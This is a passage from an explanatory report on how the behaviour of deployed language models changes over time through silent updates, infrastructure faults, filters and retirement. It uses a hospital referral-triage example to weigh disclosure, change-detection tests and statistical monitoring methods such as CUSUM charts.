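Suppose a new version catches six of the 12 urgent letters that the hospital's model missed, but misses six others. The miss rate is still 2%. *D* on the 600 urgent letters is also 2%, because 12 outcomes changed, and the hospital can read those 12 letters. If all six new misses concern children, the new version may be unacceptable even though the miss rate is the same. Some of the 12 outcomes may have changed by chance, so the hospital would also need to know how often the old version gives different results when it is run again on the same letters.

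### Changes under the same name

The 2023 study compared two versions that OpenAI offered under separate dates. Later studies have found large changes behind a single name.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports an October 2025 test of how OpenAI's models handle people with delusions or conspiracy theories. Another model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. The paper compares the results with another project's August run of the same prompts. In August, the model behind the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in test methods probably doesn't explain the change.

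That change was an improvement, but it would still have made a risk assessment from August wrong. Behaviour also differed between interfaces. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the chat website, so test results from one would not have been accurate for the other.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tracked bias over 13 months and 248,400 requests in which models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Within a year, suppliers had retired two of the four models from September 2025, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its extra investment in founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of the original. The retired models' successors showed the same bias to different degrees.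 An audit report that the bias existed would still have been correct, but any figure it gave for the size of the bias would have been out of date.

Behaviour can also change when the model identifier stays the same and the supplier promises not to alter the model's weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 over 768 matched trials with moral dilemmas. When asked for a little reasoning before each answer, the model wrote 279 characters on average in June and none in August. With reasoning off, the order of the options had about half as much effect in August as in June, while the effect of rewording the question stayed the same to three decimal places. An overall bias score could have missed this change. The researchers could not tell which part of the service had changed.

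*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a similar case. In September 2026, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day for its knowledge cutoff date. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August. Its responses to the study's prompts also changed in character on those six days, although its scores for presidential actions barely changed. A model's statements about its own training are unreliable, but the coincidence suggests that users were getting a different model or configuration on those days.

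These cases do not show how common such changes are, and researchers are more likely to write up a change than a period without one. Chauvin and colleagues come closer to estimating a base rate. They checked 189 access points from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or less than one suspected change per access point per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 access points, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models whose weights are public. Their method works only where a provider reveals token probabilities, and it does not show whether a change affects anyone's work.

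The newer measurements confirm that a model's behaviour can change a great deal within weeks, and they show that this can happen even under model names that the customer had reason to think were stable. They give little support to the popular idea that models steadily get worse.

### Instructions, filters, documents and tools

A supplier can change a product's behaviour in minutes by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 when users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

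Safety filters can change as well. Between June and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to answer two veterinary dilemmas that it had previously answered. It refused nearly all of 480 such requests with reasoning off, but none of 480 with a fixed reasoning budget. Whether the tool works for a veterinary clinic could therefore depend on its reasoning setting.

Organisations often change a model's reasoning setting themselves, because reasoning takes time and money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share rose. Kaplan induced the drift on purpose and tested only two small models, one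 of which doesn't reason, so the result may not apply to large commercial models. It is still a good reason to treat switching off reasoning as a change to the approved system.

An organisation can control retrieved documents more easily, though it is perhaps also more likely to forget about them. Suppose the hospital's model looks up the clinic's referral criteria before it judges each letter. If a clerk uploads a draft that omits one urgent condition, the model may start missing that condition the same afternoon, even though the supplier has changed nothing and the model's version number is the same.

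Tools can add abilities that nobody tested, as when the VA's chat tool gained web search. A model's correct work can also be useless if the software around it can't read the reply. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 in an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions needing several facts. The March version matched the expected answer 1.2% of the time, partly because the agent's software could not read replies in the wrong format. The June version matched it 37.8% of the time. Updating the agent's software could have a similar effect even if the model stayed the same.

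### Routing and numerical precision

Suppliers run one model on thousands of machines, and a fault in that infrastructure can change the model's answers. Anthropic had three such faults at once in August and September 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them, and its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company closed the incident on 17 September.

The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some were affected much more than others, because a user whose first request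 went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished extending it to its own platforms and Google's on 16 September.

The second fault corrupted token selection, so a Thai or Chinese word might appear in an English answer. It affected Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, and Opus 4 and 4.1 for a shorter time. Anthropic did not say what percentage of users were affected.

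The third fault arose from numerical precision. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but some steps on its Google-designed chips used 32-bit numbers. Different steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes excluded the most probable token from selection. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only under certain loads and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

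Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company withdrew the change from Haiku on 4 September and from Opus on 12 September. It again did not report what share of users was affected.

Anthropic had tests and released changes to small groups first. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. It blamed the delay partly on noisy evaluations, and partly on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, which kept its test scores up. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests that run continuously on the systems customers use.

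An average is a poor way to detect this kind of fault. Suppose, in the hospital example, that the wrong servers double the miss rate from 2% to 4%. If they handle 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises to about 2.02%, a change too small for any realistic test to detect. If they handle 16%, it still rises only to about 2.3%. But a hospital whose requests keep returning to the wrong server has a miss rate of 4%, and it couldn't tell this from the supplier's overall figures.

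Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. These changes were accidental, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a supplier's promise to give notice of changes, because a supplier can't announce a change it doesn't know it has made.

### The world changes

Input drift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of inputs *x* that reach the system, such as a larger share of handwritten letters. Concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the chance that *y* is the right answer for a given input *x*, such as when the correct decision about the same letter changes.

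Suppose that, under a new guideline, patients with a certain symptom need an appointment within a week. Five letters a day that used to be routine are now urgent, and the model flags none of them. The hospital now receives 30 urgent letters a day, and the model misses an average of 5.5 of them, or 18%. The daily figures look normal because the same number of letters arrives and the model flags as many as before. If clinicians don't update the answers in the old test, the model's measured miss rate will still be 2%.

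Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how often predictive models get worse with time. They used 32 sets of data on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and four standard types of model. In each simulated deployment they trained a model on one year of data, then tested it on data from a later date. They divided the later error by the error at the start:

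relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at deployment

In a study of 128 combinations of model and data, performance worsened over time in 91%. Some declined gradually, and others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. The researchers had excluded data with sudden jumps, so the abrupt failures came without an obvious warning.

The 91% is the share of combinations that deteriorated, and it doesn't measure how badly. Squared error may exaggerate the deterioration for the 11 sets of share prices, because if a share doubles in price, the same percentage error produces four times the squared error.

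Vela and colleagues conclude that "concept drift", which they use loosely to mean any change in the data over time, can't fully explain why the models deteriorated. In one sense, drift defined that broadly must explain it, because an unaltered model always applies the same rule, so its error can grow only if the new data differ from the old. More usefully, they found that visible changes in the data were a poor guide to which models would fail. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while a simpler model stayed accurate.

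The language-model studies from 2025 and 2026 neither confirm nor contradict this result, because they mostly repeated fixed questions. Repeating fixed questions can show how the product has changed, but not the effect of changes in the world. The hospital also cannot use the 91% figure, because it comes from models that predicted numbers and were trained on a single year of data.

### The users change

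*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, lists changes in human behaviour and task scope among those that can undermine an earlier safety claim. Such changes can also undermine safety claims about software.

Suppose the nurse who checks the unflagged letters at first catches half of the urgent ones that the model missed, so only 1% of urgent letters wait in the ordinary queue. The nurse reads hundreds of letters a day but finds an urgent one only about every four days, and might naturally start skimming. If the nurse later catches only one in ten of the urgent letters that the model missed, 1.8% of urgent letters wait. The residual risk has then nearly doubled, although the model performs exactly as it did in testing. The nurse also reports fewer of the model's misses, so a manager who counts reports will think the model has improved.

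New uses can be just as hard to see. A receptionist might start telling callers that their referral isn't urgent because the model hasn't flagged it. The hospital tested the model for deciding which letters to read first, where a letter it missed would still be read eventually. But a patient who is told their case isn't urgent may stop calling about worsening symptoms.

### An agent's memory grows

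Some agents save notes about past work and consult them later. If the hospital's system could do this, it might note that one doctor's referrals are usually routine. That could be helpful, but if the doctor moved to a cancer clinic, the system might treat urgent referrals as routine. The supplier would not find this problem by testing the system with an empty memory. Two hospitals using the same model could also end up with systems that behave differently, because their saved notes would differ.

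*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) examines stored rules for AI coding agents in one software project. A snapshot from 14 October contained 47 statements that were no longer true. When Claude models audited the rules, a single pass by the best performer, Sonnet 5.5, found about half of these statements on average. Nine passes by three models all missed the same 12. The audits did best with rules that contradicted another current file, finding 30 of 37. They found two of the five errors that could be detected only from the project's history.

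False alarms were rare, so such audits are worth running, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The study counts stale rules but doesn't measure how often they led an agent to make a mistake. Its most useful warning is that tests with planted errors can overstate how many real errors a checker will find. Opus 5.5 found 83% of the errors planted by the researcher but only 41% of the real ones. A hospital that plants urgent letters to test its nurse could similarly overestimate how many the nurse catches if the planted letters are easier to spot than the ones the model really misses.

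Agents that learn from feedback can also change when the source of the feedback changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studies agents that adapt to another model's judgements. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the judge, the average strength of the effect was 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but exactly zero in all eight identical runs in June. The study attributes this to an unannounced update to the model, having checked that the procedure and the model's identifier were the same. That may be right, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros.

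## Can a customer tell when the supplier has changed the model?

A customer can often tell from a model's answers that something has changed, and the test may cost less than a dollar. It is harder to find out what changed, or whether the supplier's published safety tests still apply. Pinning a version helps, but the supplier can still change much of the product.

### What pinning a version fixes

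An alias is convenient because it gives the customer each new version automatically. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" refers to the model currently behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists moves to a new version in June, August, October and November 2026. A hospital using this alias could tell from the dates when its test results had stopped applying, but the entries don't describe how the model's behaviour changed. In the same entries, OpenAI recommends other models for services that people depend on.

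Abraham and Bucknall found from DeepSeek's release notes that its alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months. An approval that named only the alias and was reviewed yearly would therefore cover about six different models between reviews.

A pinned version should keep the same weights, but the supplier can still change the safety filters, the hidden instructions, and the software and chips that run the model. These can also differ between hosts, the companies that run other developers' models. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not. Storing weights less precisely, known as quantisation, saves money but can change some answers. Together AI discloses that it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b at a reduced precision called MXFP4, while Groq runs the same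 weights at a precision it doesn't disclose.

A supplier may also fix a model without renaming it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the hospital had tested GPT-6 Luna on scanned letters on 24 September, the miss rate it measured would have been out of date the next day, and probably too high.

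### What suppliers disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of what suppliers disclose about changes after release. It has 29 questions on matters such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine developers that sell access to their own models, and used four further questions to score seven hosts. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

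| What the developer does | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Exposes version identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

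OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers could select "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't link its results to that dated version. Anthropic is the only supplier that partly provides such a link. It names the released version of Claude Opus 4.7 as the one it evaluated, although some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions.

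Even an exact model name would not prove much, because the supplier's own software reports it. Customers have no independent way to check that the weights, instructions and filters behind the name match those described in the safety report.

Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but these cover launches and prices better than changes to existing models. Abraham and Bucknall say in their text that four developers document behaviour changes, but their accompanying score puts the number at three. Two developers flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven developers with both a chat website and a programming interface discloses which dated version the website is using.

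The scorecard has larger limits than the inconsistent count. One person scored the developers, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore them. Both relied on public documents and ordinary customer access, so a zero means they found no public evidence, and a developer may do better in private contracts. They consulted many of the documents in May 2026, before the GPT-6 models came out. The totals also combine very different things. For example, Cohere came second even though its terms prohibit customers from benchmarking its models.

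Some hosts already disclose more. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes whenever they do. A customer can record the hash at approval and request the same deployment later. The customer must still trust Replicate to run the files the hash identifies, but the example shows that technical obstacles don't explain why other suppliers disclose less.

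### Detecting a change from the answers

Asking a model to identify itself doesn't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually gave their family name and developer correctly, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make one company's model give another company's name.

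A better approach is to compare the model's answers with its own earlier ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, published a method that needs only the text of the answers. A customer could use it like this:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. The researchers used 25 requests to continue a short passage from Wikipedia.
2. At approval, collect ten answers to each prompt and save all 250.
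3. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and collect another 250 answers.
4. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both have the same character.
5. Calculate how far apart the old and new sets are.
6. Check how often chance alone would put them that far apart.

The distance in step 5 is:

*D* = *S*(old, old) + *S*(new, new) − 2 × *S*(old, new)

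*S* is the average similarity between pairs of answers. If nothing has changed, a new answer should resemble an old one about as much as two old answers resemble each other, so *D* should be close to zero.

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word label. At approval the model answered "urgent" nine times in ten, and now it answers "urgent" six times in ten. If, for simplicity, two answers score 1 when they match and 0 when they differ, then *S*(old, old) is 0.80, *S*(new, new) is 0.47 and *S*(old, new) is 0.58, which makes *D* about 0.11.

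For step 6, the customer mixes the 20 answers, deals them at random into two groups of ten and calculates *D* again. Repeating this many times shows how large *D* tends to be when the grouping is random. In this example, *D* is at least 0.11 in about 30% of the random groupings, so the result is weak evidence of a change. If most of the 25 prompts showed a similar shift in the combined test, chance would be a poor explanation.

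In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that software can recognise their text). Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test caught every such swap they tried, except for some between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, which it caught about three times in four.

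The researchers then tested 31 endpoints, or access points, through which nine companies sold Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. No audit cost more than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed the connection and shared no results with the companies before publication.

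Those audits used Meta's weights as a reference. A customer of a closed model can only compare against the model's earlier answers, so it needs to save some when it approves the model. By the time anyone suspects a change, the old version may no longer be available.

Cai and colleagues got much weaker results when they used the same method to look for quantisation in smaller models. It detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. They also point out that a dishonest supplier could send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise well-known test prompts and answer those with the real model. A hospital that tested with its own unpublished letters would be harder to fool.

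### Cheaper and more frequent checks

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year if the hospital ran it every day on an unchanged model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that addresses this by adding up the evidence from successive checks before declaring a change. Each check takes 800 requests with very short answers. In controlled trials, the monitor detected a change of model, software or quantisation at the first check afterwards, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

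Checking can be far cheaper if the supplier reveals token probabilities. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over ten requests at each time. The method could detect a single step of further training.

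*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) then described a way to do nearly as well without the probabilities. At the lowest temperature, a model gives the same first token to most prompts every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and small fluctuations in the arithmetic decide which one the model gives. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it gives the same token every time.

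The method sends each of five such prompts three times per check. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same token all three times to a given prompt, but it would do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

The two studies compared methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher change score than an unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

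| Method | What the customer must be able to see or set | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison | Answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied prompts | Answers at the lowest temperature | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The first three scores come from one set of altered models and the last from a larger set, so small differences between the last score and the others mean little. Many of the alterations were tiny, which helps explain why Gao and colleagues' method scored low.

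The cheap methods depend on features that suppliers can withdraw. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers, returned token probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, offers neither token probabilities nor a choice of temperature, so customers cannot use the first cheap method on it or, at least in its published form, the second.

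Where the second method works, it detects real changes. Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched Together AI's announcement that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. The eight changes amount to more than two per endpoint per year, well above the rate in the log-probability study. The period was short and most of the endpoints were inexpensive, so the figure may not apply to the largest suppliers.

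### Why a detected change may not matter

These tests check whether the answers come from the same distribution, but a hospital cares whether the model still finds urgent letters. Gao and colleagues compared distance between distributions with difference in accuracy on programming problems, where software can check the answers. Distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some pairs of models were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both were nearly always wrong, but in different ways.

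An alarm can have a mundane cause. In December 2025, the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In November, the monitor had raised an alarm at nearly every check of another host, DeepInfra, while the same model was completely stable on its developer's own service. When an endpoint varies that much, there is no stable baseline for later checks, and a customer might reasonably choose a different host for that reason alone.

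A monitor can also miss real changes. Prompts made only of text could not have revealed the image bug in GPT-6 Luna. A test based on Wikipedia passages would probably not detect a supplier's change to a filter that affects letters about child abuse.

The hospital therefore also needs tests based on its own work. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers write down how a model must behave, group their tests by type of risk, and block an update until it meets the standard for each group. For the hospital, one rule might fix the exact format of the flag and another might limit how many letters about children the model misses. In exploratory trials on several model versions, these targeted tests found failures that did not show in the overall scores.

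A customer can block an update only if it controls when the update happens. With a pinned version, the hospital can test the replacement while the old model keeps running. A silent update is already in use by the time a test can detect it. The hospital can then only restrict the system, switch it off or accept the new behaviour.

### Why suppliers don't always give notice

Suppliers have to make some changes without advance notice. If users discover a way to make a model give dangerous instructions, announcing the repair beforehand could tell more people about the weakness before it is fixed. Chauvin and colleagues list new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) among the reasons for updates, along with better performance and lower costs. A supplier may also need to replace a failed machine within minutes, and its customers would not want it to wait.

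Suppliers' commercial reasons for not disclosing changes are less persuasive to customers. Abraham and Bucknall propose a system of disclosure triggers but expect suppliers to resist it because it would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom to make changes. Customers may also stop reading notices if they come too often.

Urgency is a reason to skip advance notice, but it doesn't justify saying nothing afterwards. In its entry about the image bug, OpenAI named the affected models and told customers which tests to repeat, without delaying the repair.

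### Notice and the right to test

A hospital negotiating a contract would therefore want notice of any planned change and a period in which both versions are available. For an urgent change, it needs a prompt report of when it happened and which part of the product it affected. The terms should cover changes to filters, hidden instructions and hosting as well as the model.

The customer also needs clear permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking. Cohere does so explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them. That is a cautious reading, because a hospital that checks a model on its own letters is not building a rival, and OpenAI advises customers to test replacements. An independent tester, or a hospital that wants to publish its findings, could still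 worry about the rules. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. Written permission to test, and to share the results with regulators and other hospitals, would remove the doubt.

### Retirement dates

A pinned version eventually disappears. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. The version of GPT-5 dated August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, so a customer who pinned it at release could keep it for about 16 months. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, shut down with the model they are based on.

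A supplier can give less notice than it generally promises. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI doesn't explain on its retirement page why it gave three months' notice for these models instead of six. It recommends replacing them with GPT-6 Luna, which had been available for about three weeks when the notice appeared.

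OpenAI's email about earlier retirements, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, gave better reliability and a simpler choice of models as the reasons. Those are real benefits, since every old version takes up computing capacity and staff time. But retirement forces a customer whose system works well to switch models and pay for new tests.

Each host sets its own date for retiring a model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Moving to another host can therefore give the hospital more time, although it would have to check that the model behaved the same way there. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running. In 2025, Microsoft advised Azure customers to test new versions before the old ones retired, and warned that some versions had a retirement date but no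 deprecation period beforehand.

The notice period limits how much evidence the hospital can gather. It could run its 600 old letters through the replacement in a day, but if its referrals have changed since those letters were collected, it also needs new ones. At 25 urgent letters a day, collecting another 600 takes 24 working days, plus the time clinicians need to label them. Three months' notice is enough if the hospital starts promptly.

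Two weeks would yield only 250 urgent letters. The replacement could miss no more than four of them for the test to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 4%. A model with a true miss rate of 2%, the same as the old model's appeared to be, would fail that test about 56% of the time.

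## How can monitoring tell real drift from chance?

The hospital can test a model before switching to it, but afterwards must judge it by its daily results, which vary even when nothing has changed. With 25 urgent letters a day and a steady 2% miss rate, the model misses none on about 60% of days and at least two on about 9%. If the true rate rose to 5%, the model would still miss none on 28% of days. A single day's results are therefore weak evidence of whether the miss rate has changed.

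### What the hospital can measure

| Signal | Example at the hospital | When the hospital knows it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of handwritten letters | At once | It can change without affecting errors |
| Outputs | Number of letters flagged | At once | The model can flag the usual number but choose the wrong letters |
| Staff overrides | Letters the nurse moves to the urgent pile | The same day | They fall if the nurse stops checking |
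| True errors | Urgent letters the model missed | After a second reading or the patient's appointment | The hospital may check too few letters |

True errors are the most informative signal and the slowest to arrive. The overall miss rate *R* depends on two things:

*R* = the sum over all groups *g* of *w<sub>g</sub>* × *r<sub>g</sub>*

Here *w<sub>g</sub>* is the share of urgent letters that belong to group *g*, and *r<sub>g</sub>* is the model's miss rate for that group. Monitoring inputs can reveal a change in the shares, which is harmless if the miss rates are similar, as when a new practice joins and its letters resemble everyone else's. But it can't detect the effect of a new guideline that makes a symptom urgent, because the letters look the same as before. In the earlier example, the miss rate rose to 18% after such a change.

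Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their detector compared recent images, and a model's predictions about them, with older ones. It detected the first wave after a delay, but the model's average accuracy at identifying 14 conditions barely changed. Input monitoring also needs a lot of data. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a clear result, while samples of 4,000, which the hospital would take eight days to collect, revealed a 40% increase.

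*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) favours methods that react only to harmful shifts, because harmless ones should not lead to costly intervention. Kore and colleagues suggest that when an alarm detects any shift in the inputs, harmful or not, the organisation can respond more cheaply by paying experts to label new cases. That is sensible, provided that the experts also label some cases when the inputs haven't shifted.

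Overrides are a convenient measure because staff already produce them in their normal work. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies suggest comparing an AI tool's output with the radiologist's final report as a substitute for measuring its accuracy. This works less well if the radiologist has seen the tool's answer and tends to accept it, because the two can then agree more often while both are wrong.

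To learn the true errors, the hospital can have a clinician read letters without seeing the model's flags, or wait for the specialist's verdict. If the ordinary queue is ten weeks long, waiting adds ten weeks to every time calculated below. True labels are often late, expensive or never available, as practitioners told Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*) therefore want separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for losses in performance. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US drug regulator had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

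### Comparing a recent window with the baseline

The simplest test compares the miss rate in a recent window, such as the last ten days, with the baseline:

*z* = (recent rate − baseline rate) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>recent</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>baseline</sub>)]

Here *p* is the miss rate in both sets of letters combined, and each *n* is the number of urgent letters in one set. If the underlying miss rate has not changed, *z* exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time.

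Suppose clinicians check every letter for ten days and find that the model missed 12 of 250 urgent ones, or 4.8%. The baseline was 12 in 600, so the pooled miss rate *p* is 2.8% and *z* is about 2.2. Chance alone would produce a *z* at least that high a little over 1% of the time. That is good evidence of drift if the hospital had planned to run the test only once.

An alarm is much weaker evidence of drift if the hospital runs the test every morning and stops at the first alarm. Twenty independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Ten-day windows overlap, so their false alarms tend to cluster, but they still occur. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it forever.

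Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated streams of results in which nothing changed. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after each new result, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in another. When Li introduced a change, 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset raised an alarm before the change.

A stricter test doesn't help much. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of 250 daily tests below 5%, the hospital could allow each test a 0.02% chance of a false alarm. It would then need about 18 misses in the 250-letter window to raise an alarm, but a rise to 5% would produce only 12 or 13 on average. A longer window would reduce the noise but mix letters from before and after the change.

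### A running total of the evidence

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids choosing a window. It keeps a score that rises with each miss and falls slightly with each urgent letter the model catches. Surgical departments often use such charts, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites their use on clinical AI. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the formula for outcomes that are either a success or a failure:

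*S<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *S<sub>t−1</sub>* + *W<sub>t</sub>*)

To look for a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 5%, the hospital would use these steps:

- For a miss, *W* = ln(0.05 ÷ 0.02) = +0.916.
- For a catch, *W* = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.98) = −0.031.

Each step in the score is the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at a 5% miss rate than at a 2% rate. One miss raises the score by more than 29 catches lower it. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of good results doesn't cancel out later bad ones. The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*. If *h* is 5, six misses among 20 urgent letters would be enough to trigger the alarm.

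The average delay follows from the average step. At a 5% miss rate, the score rises by 0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031, or about 0.0163 per letter. At 2%, it would fall by about 0.0121 per letter if it could go below zero. An approximation due to the statistician Abraham Wald then gives:

letters needed to detect the rise = (*h* + e<sup>−*h*</sup> − 1) ÷ 0.0163

letters between false alarms = (e<sup>*h*</sup> − *h* − 1) ÷ 0.0121

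At a threshold of 5 and with unrounded steps, the hospital needs about 246 urgent letters to detect the rise, and it gets a false alarm about once in 11,700 urgent letters. If clinicians independently check every letter, detection takes ten working days, during which the rise causes about 7 extra misses. If they check one letter in five, they see only five urgent letters a day, so detection takes 49 working days and the rise causes about 37 extra misses.

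Checking everything would defeat the purpose of the model, because someone would have to read all 500 letters. Even one in five means reading 100 random letters a day, or more than three hours' work at two minutes each, to find five urgent ones. A different threshold costs nothing in reading time:

| Threshold | Urgent letters needed to detect a rise to 5% | Working days if clinicians check all letters | Working days if they check one in five | Urgent letters between false alarms |
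|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 126 | 5 | 25 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 185 | 7 | 37 | 4,100 |
| 5 | 246 | 10 | 49 | 11,700 |
| 6 | 307 | 12 | 61 | 32,600 |

Raising the threshold by one point delays detection by about 60 more letters but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. When clinicians check one letter in five, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once in nine years, which is probably more cautious than the hospital needs. A threshold of 3 gives one a year and halves the delay. Unless false alarms are very expensive to investigate, the hospital should prefer 3, because faster detection prevents about 18 missed letters.

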